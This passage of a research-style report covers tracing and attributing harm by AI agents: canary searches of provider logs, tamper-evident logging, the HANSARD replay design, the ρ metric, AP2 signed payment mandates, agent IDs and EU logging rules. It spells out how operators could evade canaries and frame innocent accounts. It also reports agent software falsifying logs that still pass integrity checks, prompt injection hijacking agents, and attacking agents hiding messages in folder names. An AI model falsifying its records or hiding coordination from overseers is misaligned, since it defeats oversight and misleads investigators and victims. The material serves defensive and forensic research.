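| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

In general rephrasing, the operator's software rewords everything without knowing which properties to look for. In informed rewriting, it has the full list of properties and replaces each one it finds. Properties of web pages survived best, probably because a page's purpose appears in the menu, the headings and the text, and the software tends to miss some of these repetitions. By contrast, a property of a conversation may appear in only one message.

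The web and cyber results may be too favourable. In both settings the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to work with. The false-match rate for cyber tasks also comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single extra match would have raised it by about 0.7 percentage points. The conversation tests used 180,000 conversations, but a small language model generated all of them. Real people might be angrier, vaguer or more repetitive, which could make the false-match rate quite different.

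### About 1,500 wrong candidates

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% produces many false matches when the provider has to search a large number of conversations. Suppose 100,000 conversations are active in the time window and one of them is the agent's. The search will probably find the agent's conversation, but it will also match about 1,500 unrelated ones. A conversation picked at random from the matches has less than a one in 1,500 chance of being the right one.

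The authority can use a stricter test. When the researchers planted nine properties and required six of them to match, the false-match rate fell to 0.20% and the detection rate to 79.0%. In the same example, the search would return about 200 wrong candidates instead of 1,500, but it would miss the agent about one time in five. Each candidate would have roughly a one in 250 chance of being the right one.

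Given these numbers, a match is only a lead. It may justify preserving the matching accounts' logs for a few weeks, but not closing the accounts, let alone accusing anyone.

Investigators can narrow the list in several ways. The ranking helps if the agent's session contains more of the planted properties than the others. A shorter time window also leaves fewer sessions to search. The provider could compare the replies its model wrote in each candidate session with the messages the victim received. That should eliminate nearly all the innocent sessions, unless the operator's software reworded the replies before sending them.

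The authority could also repeat the test with a new random set of properties. If the errors in the two tests were independent, about 22 of the 100,000 innocent conversations would match both times at the 1.5% rate, and the agent would match both times with a probability of about 93%. With the stricter setting, the expected number of innocent conversations matching both times would be less than one, but the chance of finding the agent twice would fall to about 62%. Real errors would not be fully independent, because a long, emotional conversation may contain many of the properties in any set the authority draws.

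If the agent's provider is not taking part in the search, every candidate is innocent. The fingerprint search that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield carried the same danger. Asking more providers makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds innocent people to the list.

### What it costs to evade a canary

Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion makes the agent worse at its job, because the properties are part of what the agent needs to understand. They do not claim that evasion is impossible.

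The arithmetic partly supports them. If an operator's software completely removes 15 of the 30 conversation properties from everything the agent reads, the operator escapes when at least three of the five secret properties are among those 15, which happens half the time. Removing 20 properties raises the chance of escape to about 81%. The operator would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

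Informed rewriting also degraded the agent's work. When the researchers planted nine properties in conversations, it made the messages more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. An agent that lost this many numbers would be bad at fraud. In the cyber tests, informed rewriting reduced the share of challenges that the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six planted properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven. The researchers did not measure these losses at the settings in the table, so nobody knows exactly how much performance an operator would lose by bringing detection down to 19.2%.

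An operator could instead make the agent ignore any conversation that contains too many of the listed properties. In the stricter conversation setting, this would prevent every match, but the agent would also abandon 84.0% of ordinary conversations. That might not much deter a scammer who sends messages at almost no cost, who could contact about six times as many people to make up for it. An operator targeting one particular person could not compensate this way.

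An operator who suspected that a message was marked could also confuse the search by passing the message on to other people's agents, so that innocent accounts would match too. This would be a kind of false flag, as in the Olympic Destroyer attack. The copies would reach the other agents later, so the authority could use its record of when the suspect agent read the message to exclude those accounts, but only if the time window was short enough.

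### Searching after a delay

A canary works only if the agent is still active and the provider still has the log of the agent reading it. The second condition is usually easier to meet, because the authority can ask for a search within hours, whereas the agent may have stopped long before anyone discovers the harm.

In the earlier example, the agent receives an instruction on day 0 and commits a harmful act on day 150, and the provider deletes records after 180 days. Suppose investigators find on day 215 that the agent still answers messages, so they send it a canary and learn which account it uses. The provider still has the log from day 150 and can now look up what that account's agent did that day. But it has already deleted the instruction from day 0, and identifying the account does not recover it.

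The investigators would also be assuming that the agent used the same account on both days. If the operator moved it to a new account on day 180, the canary would identify only the new one, and the provider would need payment details or some other record to connect the two. This is a realistic worry, given the account cycling that Google describes.

If the agent has stopped, investigators may still be able to use something it read earlier. Chocron and colleagues count any long enough passage of the agent's input as a possible canary if no other session in the window contains it. For example, a web server might have sent the agent an error message with a unique request number on day 150. If the victim kept a copy and the agent passed the number on to its model, the provider could search for it on day 215. Properties of meaning would work much less well here, because nobody would have planted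 a secret random set of them on day 150.

After an intrusion, a company could also leave marked files on its network for months in case the agent comes back. Each file raises an alert when something opens it. The model provider can then search its records around the time of the alert, however long the agent waited.

A canary still works if a timer wakes a hosted agent after five months, because the agent has to call its model again. It is useless against a plain script, which passes nothing to a model. On the first server, for example, JADEPUFFER scheduled a single line of ordinary code to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

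If an agent wrote the script, its provider may still have a record of it. Investigators who recover the script from the victim's computer could ask providers to search their logs of model output for the same text. They would have to ask before the providers deleted their logs from the day the agent wrote it.

When one agent acts on material that another left behind, a canary leads only to the operator of the agent that acted. Investigators would then need that operator's help to trace the material to its source.

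### Models with no provider

An attack cannot be linked to a provider account if the operator runs the model on private hardware, and Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their proposal. The proposal can still cover some uses of open-weight models, because many people run them through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which can keep logs like any other provider.

Chocron and colleagues think most operators of capable agents, including criminals, will keep using hosted models because they are stronger and easier to set up. The recent cases mostly support this. Even the hacker in Zhuhai, who took some care to avoid attention, sent the agent's requests directly to DeepSeek's own service.

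But an operator planning a delayed attack may care more about leaving no records than about having the best model, and may have months to prepare. Running a capable model privately also seems feasible, since Hugging Face used one on its own computers to investigate the July 2026 break-in. The operators who most want to avoid attribution are therefore the ones this method is most likely to miss. To trace them, investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as hardware purchases, network records, or the operator's own disk if they can find it.

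### Who may ask for a search

A system for tracing an agent to an account could also be used to identify a person from their writing. An official could describe the subject and style of a dissident's writing, claim that a harmful agent produced it, and ask a provider which users had discussed it with a chatbot. The provider would see only a list of the writing's properties and a time.

Chocron and colleagues propose several safeguards. Only authorised bodies could make requests, and they would have to prove their identity and give a legitimate reason. Providers would limit the number of requests and log each one for auditors. They would run the search internally, so the requesting body would not receive unrelated conversations. They would also review matches through their abuse or legal process before acting on them.

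These rules are sensible but leave some gaps. If a search returns 1,500 candidates, someone at the provider may have to read parts of 1,500 private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Automatically comparing the conversations with the victim's messages could reduce how many a person has to read, and it would be reasonable to require this step before anyone looks at the results.

Auditors would also need to know that the authority had planted the canary. Otherwise the authority could pick a suspect first and then choose properties that fit that suspect. To prevent this, the authority could deposit a sealed copy of the secret set with a court or an auditor before contacting the agent. After the search, the auditor could check that the set matched the sealed copy and that the authority had drawn it at random.

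The provider also has to keep the request secret from the operator, who might otherwise shut the agent down. Secrecy is reasonable during an investigation, but innocent customers on the list would not know that anyone had searched their conversations. They could challenge a mistake only if the provider told them afterwards.

Chocron and colleagues leave it to providers and authorities to choose a match threshold based on the consequences of a false match. If the provider only plans to send a warning, it could accept fairly weak matches, because a mistaken warning does little harm to an innocent customer. Before it gives a customer's name to the police, it should require a much stronger match and separate evidence, such as a logged reply identical to the one the victim received.

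## Harm spread across many agents, and logs the suspects control

Finding one agent's account may not settle who caused a harm if many agents took part. If interchangeable agents share a harmful task, removing any one of them may not prevent the harm, so none seems to be the cause. The records of what they did may also come from the system under suspicion. HANSARD, the recording design proposed by Sardianos and colleagues, deals with both problems.

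### Three agents with the same instruction

Suppose an operator tells each of three agents, X, Y and Z, to delete a former client's backup if it still exists on 30 May. X deletes it that day, and Y and Z find it gone and do nothing. A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without X. It would have, because Y or Z would have deleted the backup instead. The harm would also have happened without Y or Z, because X deleted the backup.

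Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect "attribution laundering". The effect can also arise by accident, as it probably did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

If one operator runs all three agents, the operator is a cause even if no single agent seems to be, because nobody would have deleted the backup without the operator's instruction. Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents belong to different companies. Srinivasan, on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's. If nobody recorded what passed between them, the victim can hardly show whose agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

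### Hashes, chains and numbers

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

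| No. | Entry | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator asks for the files to go on 30 May | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | Agent schedules the task | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Task starts on 30 May | 9c07 | b3e8 |
| 4 | Agent deletes the files | b3e8 | 61d2 |

If someone changes entry 1 to make it look as if the operator asked for an extra copy of the files, the entry's hash changes too. Entry 2 still contains the original hash, 4f1a, so the mismatch exposes the alteration. If someone removes entry 3, the entry numbers skip from 2 to 4, and an investigator can see that exactly one entry is missing.

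Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash and renumber the entries. Checkpoints guard against this. The recorder publishes the latest entry number and hash at regular intervals, or gives them to someone the suspect cannot influence. If the checkpoint is "entry 4, 61d2", a rewritten log will not match it. A checkpoint also reveals when the end of a log is missing. The design in *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) flags a log as cut short if its last number is lower than the one in a signed checkpoint.

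Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different places. The chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits and nine out of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Sealing the entries in batches fixed this. The chain also missed every fork, where someone keeps two internally consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. Public checkpoints exposed all the forks. *NovaFabric* (2026) has several independent parties sign each checkpoint, so that a dishonest operator cannot easily give different people different checkpoints.

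None of this reveals anything that was never recorded. Suppose the operator sent another instruction on 2 March through an app that wasn't being recorded. The log would still run from 1 to 4, and every hash would match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the people who run an agent can leave an action out of their log, the log may be identical whether or not the action happened, so no check of that log alone can show that it is complete.

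In Zhao's example, a signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The gateway record reveals the omission but not who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it through an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

### Recording outside the agents' reach

Under HANSARD, the organisation deploying the agents publishes a sealed statement, before they start work, of which channels it will record, which it knows it will not, and how long it will keep the records. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

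Separate programs record events at five points:

- calls to the model
- calls to tools
- messages between agents
- changes to stored memory
- delegation of a task to another agent

These recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware and do not follow instructions in the material they record. They number the entries on each channel and chain them together. They also label each piece of text with its source, so an agent cannot relabel a stranger's web page as its owner's request.

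HANSARD turns the entries into a graph of possible influence. An arrow might run from an operator to an agent, from the agent to a memory it wrote, and from that memory to another agent that read it months later. The graph includes an agent's account of its own reasoning as a document, but never as a cause. Nearly everything an agent reads might have influenced its next action, so software first discards the less likely links by comparing texts. Attribution requires more than a large number of records. In the experiments in *How Far Does the Poison Travel* (2026), it improved when the records connected who authorised a task, where the task actually went, which agent first acted on it and what followed.

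The graph may also help before any harm occurs. If an agent copies text from an untrusted page into its memory without checking it, the system can raise an alert that day and set that memory aside. This would give investigators three months' warning of a harm with a 90-day delay.

HANSARD is an architecture that Sardianos and colleagues have described but not built. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an outside recorder much like the ones HANSARD would use for model calls and tools. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, the only record came from the software running the agent. They made one such program falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and adding an invented sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed the program's hash-chain check, because the entries were already false when the program sealed them. Comparing the logs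 with the outside record exposed all 28.

The researchers then fixed their rules in advance and ran a fresh test with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. AI models that read the logs without the outside record did much worse. In an earlier test on 115 altered logs, one model detected 49% of the alterations. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

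An operator who controls the outside recorder could falsify its records too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the recorder's version. However, the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the provider might no longer have its copies after several months.

### Running it again without one agent

To test whether an agent caused a harm, investigators using HANSARD rerun the recorded episode many times without that agent and measure how much the probability of harm falls. If they remove only X, Y deletes the backup and the probability does not fall. So they also remove X while making Y and Z do nothing, as in the original episode. The backup then survives, so HANSARD would report X as a cause, along with the number of agents investigators had to hold fixed, which here is two.

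This does not single out an agent if all three sent the deletion command at the same moment, because the recorded actions of Y and Z would still destroy the backup. *Audita*, a related system that Du and Chen (2026) did build, treats such agents as a joint cause. If two commands were each sufficient, each agent gets a responsibility score of one half.

Failing to find a cause does not clear anyone, because investigators can try only a limited number of combinations. Sardianos and colleagues say investigators should report how far they searched.

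Replay can also make an innocent agent look important. Someone could program an agent to do harm only if it receives a routine message from another company's agent. Removing the innocent sender would then prevent the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which attackers framed an agent in ways like this, and the innocent agent became a cause of the harm in every one. Audita never found that agent culpable, because it also requires an agent's own signed conduct to have broken a duty set in advance. An investigator using HANSARD would need a similar rule, or replay could become another way to frame an innocent agent.

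### What ρ measures

Sardianos and colleagues propose a number, ρ (rho), for how far a harm depended on the group and not on any one agent:

ρ = (v(A) − Σv({a})) / v(A)

Here A is the set of all agents, and v(S) is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove the agents in S. v(A) is the fall when they remove every agent, and Σv({a}) is the sum of the falls from removing each agent separately. The number is undefined unless removing every agent reduces the probability of harm.

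| Arrangement | Fall when each agent is removed alone | Fall when all are removed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable agents | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |
| One decisive agent and two bystanders | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |
| Three agents in a chain, each essential | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | (1 − 3) / 1 = −2 |
| Two interchangeable agents supplying one essential agent | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |

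The formula is useful because an operator who tries to hide by spreading a task over spare agents pushes ρ towards 1, which makes the attempt visible. Methods that divide responsibility can miss this. HANSARD also calculates each agent's Shapley value, which is the average difference that removing the agent makes, taken over every order in which investigators could remove the agents. This value is one third for each of three interchangeable agents and also for each agent in the chain, so only ρ distinguishes the two arrangements.

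ρ is −2 because removing any one of the three agents prevents the whole harm, so the sum counts the same harm three times. With ten essential agents ρ would be −9, although the harm would be no worse. A negative ρ does not mean that anyone has negative responsibility, and 1 − ρ is not the share of the harm that individuals caused.

The two zeros in the table are a more serious weakness. In the last row, the operator has duplicated part of the task, yet ρ is the same as when one agent did everything. An operator could hide the duplication by adding an essential agent at the end. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in mixed arrangements like this.

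A high ρ is also not evidence of intent, because companies often run spare agents so that a service keeps working when one fails. And ρ concerns agents rather than the people behind them, so to find out whether one operator was decisive, investigators should remove all of that operator's agents together.

### The evidence needed to name someone

HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have.

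| Level | Evidence | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the records | A hypothesis |
| E1 | One recorder's sealed log, checked for alterations and gaps | What the log recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus replay with a stated margin of error | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent recorders controlled by different organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

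The organisation must prepare for a level before the incident. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, which Sardianos and colleagues say is not evidence. That standard is too strict for courts. The logs that helped convict Roger Duronio were ordinary business records, so they would count as E0, but they matched one another and the printout on his dresser. The levels make more sense as a limit on what to conclude from agents' logs alone.

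The demand for independent recorders is sound, and Verizon's log served that purpose in Duronio's case. But an operator who plans to cause harm has no reason to install HANSARD, so investigators could reach E3 only if a customer, a platform or the law had required the operator to install it.

### Keeping the hash after the record is gone

Full records are bulky and often private, so companies delete them. A million hashes, at the usual 32 bytes each, take up only 32 megabytes, and they do not directly disclose what anyone wrote, so HANSARD would keep them for years after the full records are deleted.

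In the earlier example, the provider had deleted the instruction from day 0 by the time investigators asked for it. If a copy turns up in the operator's backup or with another company, investigators can calculate its hash and compare it with the hash from day 0. A match shows that this exact text existed by day 0 and that nobody has changed it since, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, but it does not show that the text is true.

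This makes waiting less useful to the operator, who can wait until the provider's full log is gone but can't then pass off a forged instruction as the original, or plausibly deny that the provider recorded something at that moment. But if every copy of the instruction is gone, investigators can't recover it directly from the hash. They could only guess the wording and test each guess, and a single wrong character or timestamp would prevent a match.

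### How accurate replay is, and what it costs

Replay is valid only if the rerun behaves like the original. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models on a provider's servers vary from run to run even at their most predictable setting, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. A model on a private computer, handling one request at a time with fixed random settings, replayed exactly. Shah tested the method only on small artificial examples with known causes. For a provider's model that changes without notice, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim unless they could estimate the effect reliably.

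Replay can go wrong unnoticed even in a system without a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved such a system at 24 points, restored it from each one and compared the reruns with the original run. The reruns diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Reruns from the same point always matched one another, so comparing only the reruns would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed every divergence.

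The final result was the same in all these runs, which suggests small divergences may not matter when the question is just whether a backup survived. But a language model might respond to a small difference by doing something else entirely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether this happens.

Removing an agent creates another difficulty. In the original run, Y asked whether the backup existed and the computer answered no. Without X, the answer should be yes, but the recording contains no such answer. Investigators would have to make up the reply unless they had a working copy of the computer system as it was on 30 May.

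Recording seems to add little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond, which is typically at least a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per event. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call and signs a record of it. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether all five recording points would be practical in a large system.

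Replay could take far more computing. To calculate ρ for the attack on Hugging Face, investigators would have to rerun it with each of about 700 agents removed in turn, with all of them removed, and with none removed. Repeating each case 100 times would mean 70,200 reruns of an attack that lasted days. Dividing responsibility exactly is even harder. In Du and Chen's tests, each additional candidate cause doubled the computing work, and only about eight candidates could be handled within a second. Investigators would have to group similar agents or test only the most important ones.

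### Channels that nobody recorded

When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, Audita failed to assign some of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale), but it did not shift the blame to anyone else in 1,200 cases. The cases were simulated, and a simpler system might do worse, because Audita blames an agent only for breaking a stated duty.

Agents in the Hugging Face attack passed messages in folder names. HANSARD would probably have captured each step as a tool call, but it might have recorded only that one agent created a folder and another listed folders, without marking this as communication. Investigators could have reconstructed the link afterwards if they had kept the folder names and thought to look.

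The sealed statement would not have helped, because a company cannot list a channel that its agents have not yet invented. The statement also depends on the operator's honesty. An operator who edits an agent's memory file by hand, bypassing the recorders, can plant an instruction for a later date without leaving a gap in any numbered log. Investigators might still notice that the agent read something no one was recorded writing.

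## Signed permission for purchases an agent makes later

A shop or bank can avoid depending on an operator's own records by requiring proof of permission before letting an agent act. Companies have taken this idea furthest in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025.

The proof is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys (long numbers). The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software calculates the signature from the document and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes a single character of the document, the check fails. A signature exposes alterations, as a tamper-evident log does, and it also shows that someone with the private key approved this exact text.

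### What the buyer approves in advance

AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a buyer who will be absent signs two "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. The checkout mandate can list acceptable items, quantities and sellers. The payment mandate can set a maximum amount, a card to use, a range of dates and, for repeated purchases, a total budget. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task, but does not require one. Its sample mandates expire after an hour.

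The agent drafts the mandates, and the buyer approves them on a screen run by ordinary software instead of a language model. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere hijacks an agent.

The standard fields of a mandate have no place for the buyer's original request. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000, but none of the conditions defined so far can express "close to the main stage". The agent would have to turn the phrase into a list of particular tickets. If it chose badly and the buyer approved the list without reading it, the signature would be evidence for the agent's interpretation of the request. A seller who finds a request too vague can make the buyer come back and confirm it.

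### Two tickets, three weeks later

On 1 June, Ana asks her agent to buy two standing tickets for a concert when they go on sale. She approves open mandates that let it buy those tickets from one named seller for up to $300. The mandates expire on 30 June. The tickets go on sale on 22 June.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a description of it with the price, $280.
2. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one accepting the basket and one authorising the payment. Hashes tie them to the basket and to Ana's open mandates.
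3. The company that holds Ana's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her conditions and issues a token for it.
4. The seller checks the basket against her conditions and passes the token to a payment processor, which checks the payment again.
5. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

| Ana's complaint | What to compare | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
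| The tickets are the wrong ones | Open checkout mandate and signed basket | If the tickets are not on her list, the seller should have refused the order |
| The price was over her limit | Open and closed payment mandates | Above $300, the wallet and the processor should have refused |
| Her permission had expired | Expiry of the open mandates and times on the receipts | After 30 June, everyone should have refused |
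| Someone stole a key | No signed record is enough | Investigators need other evidence |

These comparisons do not show why the agent chose as it did. If a planted web page led it to buy the worse of two tickets on Ana's list, the purchase would still pass every check. The mandates would limit her loss, but investigators could find the cause only in the agent's logs.

The unit of the spending limit is also ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read a signed limit of 30,000 cents as dollars would let the agent spend up to $30,000 instead of $300.

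Running totals are harder to check than single prices because someone has to keep track of earlier purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases fit within the limit and a fourth exceeds it, although the payment credential is still valid and the seller has done nothing wrong. Even with a single purchase, an agent could try to use Ana's mandates twice at the same moment. AP2 forbids this and allows payment companies to reject the duplicate, but does not require them to. *Provable Authority* (2026) mentions a proposal to add strict single use to AP2, and its own design reserves the money against the user's total limit before the agent can pay.

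A thief who stole the agent's key and a copy of the open mandates could buy only what Ana had approved, but one who stole Ana's own key could sign new mandates that would pass every check. Ana could then say, as Roger Duronio's lawyer did, that someone else had used her credentials. Investigators would have to look at which phone approved the purchase, or where the tickets went.

In one version of AP2, Ana has no key. The company that provides her agent shows her the mandate and then signs it with the company's key, so the signature proves only that the company vouched for her consent. In the other version, Ana signs with a credential from an issuer that sellers and payment companies trust. If her bank issued it, the signature can be traced to a card, and the bank should know whose card it is. Linking the key to a person then depends on how carefully the bank checked her identity.

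### An old permission in a new record

Ana signed her mandates on 1 June, but the seller and the wallet receive them on 22 June. This helps when harm is delayed. If the agent has to hand over the signed instruction when it acts, the recipient's retention period starts on that date rather than the signing date. In the earlier example, where records last 180 days, a permission signed on day 0 and presented on day 150 would still be available on day 215.

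Someone has to keep the evidence, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how it is kept or retrieved. The seller normally has the half about goods and the payment companies have the half about money, so investigators may have to match the two halves using the hash that appears in both. To protect privacy, the agent reveals only the conditions relevant to the purchase, so the seller might never see the other items on Ana's list.

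### How far the industry has got

Version 0.1 of AP2 covered purchases made while the buyer was present. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the buyer is absent. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also describes Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard developed with Mastercard. Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, explains that AP2 sets out how people express permission, while Verifiable Intent concerns how they prove it, partly by linking the user to a key that is often anchored in their device.

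Neither is a finished standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls them initial contributions that the alliance's members will evaluate and develop. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but a firm can support a protocol without using it. The documentation still places fully delegated purchases in "the near future", and its sample agents use imitation payment companies.

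Rival protocols include one from OpenAI and Stripe and another from Visa. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to make such systems work together. EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed a shared record of what each customer authorised, which could help with running totals like the grocery budget. It took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026. Customers may be slower to accept delegated buying than the industry hopes. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of respondents said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

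### Permission to do other things

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed permission that would let any service an agent uses verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person allowed the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which websites already use to let people log in with an account from another company. The user's identity could be an email account, a workplace account or a stronger digital identity. The choice matters to an investigator because anyone can open an email account under a false name.

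When the agent deleted a former client's files on 30 May, its owner's message of 1 March had already expired. If the file service had required a signed permission, it would have received its own copy that day. But people usually grant permissions that are broader than their instructions. A permission to delete anything in a folder would show that the owner had let the agent delete the files, but not that the owner had asked it to. AP2's narrow conditions are better evidence because they nearly describe the act itself.

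### Passing permission to another agent

Ana's agent might hand the job to a specialist ticket agent. If it merely sends the ticket agent a message, the seller has no proof that Ana is involved. If it shares its private key, the seller cannot tell the two agents apart. A chain of signatures avoids both problems:

1. Ana signs a permission for up to $300 that contains her agent's public key.
2. Her agent signs a permission for up to $280 that contains the ticket agent's public key.
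3. The ticket agent signs the purchase and presents all three documents.

The seller can follow the signatures back to Ana. The purchase must also meet every condition in the chain, so if her agent had written $500 by mistake, her $300 limit would still apply. AP2's rules for checking mandates already work this way, although version 0.2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

The chain establishes who gave permission, but many harmful acts need nobody's permission. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID could include or link to the name of the company running the system, earlier incidents, and the instance that created this one. In their example, a user asks one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others, each aimed at a different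 person. An investigator who found any of them could follow the links back to the original.

An attacker might invent an ID or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the issuer should sign each ID, and that existing methods for attaching records to digital content could tie the ID to the agent's output. An operator running a model privately could still issue worthless IDs, so a website would have to decide which issuers to trust.

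### Operators who refuse to identify their agents

Someone planning harm has good reason not to use an ID. The usual reply is that services can refuse to let unidentified agents take sensitive actions. Chan and colleagues more cautiously recommend limited experiments, such as slowing down unidentified agents that carry out financial transactions, and think agents without IDs should still have access to services.

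Refusal seems reasonable for payments. It would force a harmful operator to reveal their identity, steal someone else's or pass the agent off as a person. But a website can only refuse an agent it recognises, and Chan and colleagues warn that advances in AI may defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. A rule meant for agents could then require everyone to prove who or what they are.

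Refusal also helps only where a service controls access. MJ Rathbun's operator needed no payment mandate to publish a blog post, and the JADEPUFFER attacker broke into servers. Such operators still need computing power and usually a hosted model, so checks by the companies that sell these might catch some of them.

### What identification does to anonymity

If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and work out what its user had read, bought and asked about. That would expose people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone looking into an illness or planning to report their employer. A new identifier for each session makes this much harder, because only the company running the agent can easily connect the sessions. Chan and colleagues suggest that if an ID includes the user's identity, it may be right to show that part only to government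 authorities. They concede that anyone who obtains the identity could pass it on and that a data breach could expose it.

Another option is a personhood credential, which proves that a real human is behind an agent without naming them. South and colleagues think it could be combined with signed delegation. It could stop one person from posing as thousands, but it would not by itself lead investigators to that person.

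Requiring a court order before anyone learns the user's name is a better compromise, though it protects people only as well as the courts do. It also requires the company to keep the link between identifier and user. Deleting the link after a few months would make the ID useless for tracing long-delayed harm, but keeping it for years leaves more data for a thief to steal or a future government to demand.

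The case for identification is strongest for payments. Banks already identify their customers, so a signed mandate adds useful evidence with fairly little loss of privacy. Requiring identification for reading or posting would create a record of ordinary people's activity that may not exist today, and a determined operator could avoid it by having the agent pose as a person.

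## Legal duties to keep records, and who bears the burden of proof

An operator who plans harm will not volunteer evidence of it, and companies tend to delete logs they no longer need. A legislature can require companies to keep records for a minimum period, or it can make missing records count against a defendant in court. The European Union has passed laws of both kinds, but most of its record-keeping rules for AI do not apply yet.

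### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. *Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help to identify risks and to monitor how the systems perform and how people use them.

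The Act lists specific log entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. A hiring agent's log might therefore comply without showing who gave the agent its instructions.

The European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the Act's term for the person or organisation using the system. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer. For example, one could argue that a company selling an agent for year-long tasks has to keep the logs for more than a year.

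The six-month duty to keep logs may not cover the most useful one, the model company's record of requests. If a software firm builds a hiring agent on a model it rents from another company, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system, while the model company has only supplied a component.

### Which duties apply now

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

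The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The time runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a long delay before the harm does not shorten it. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

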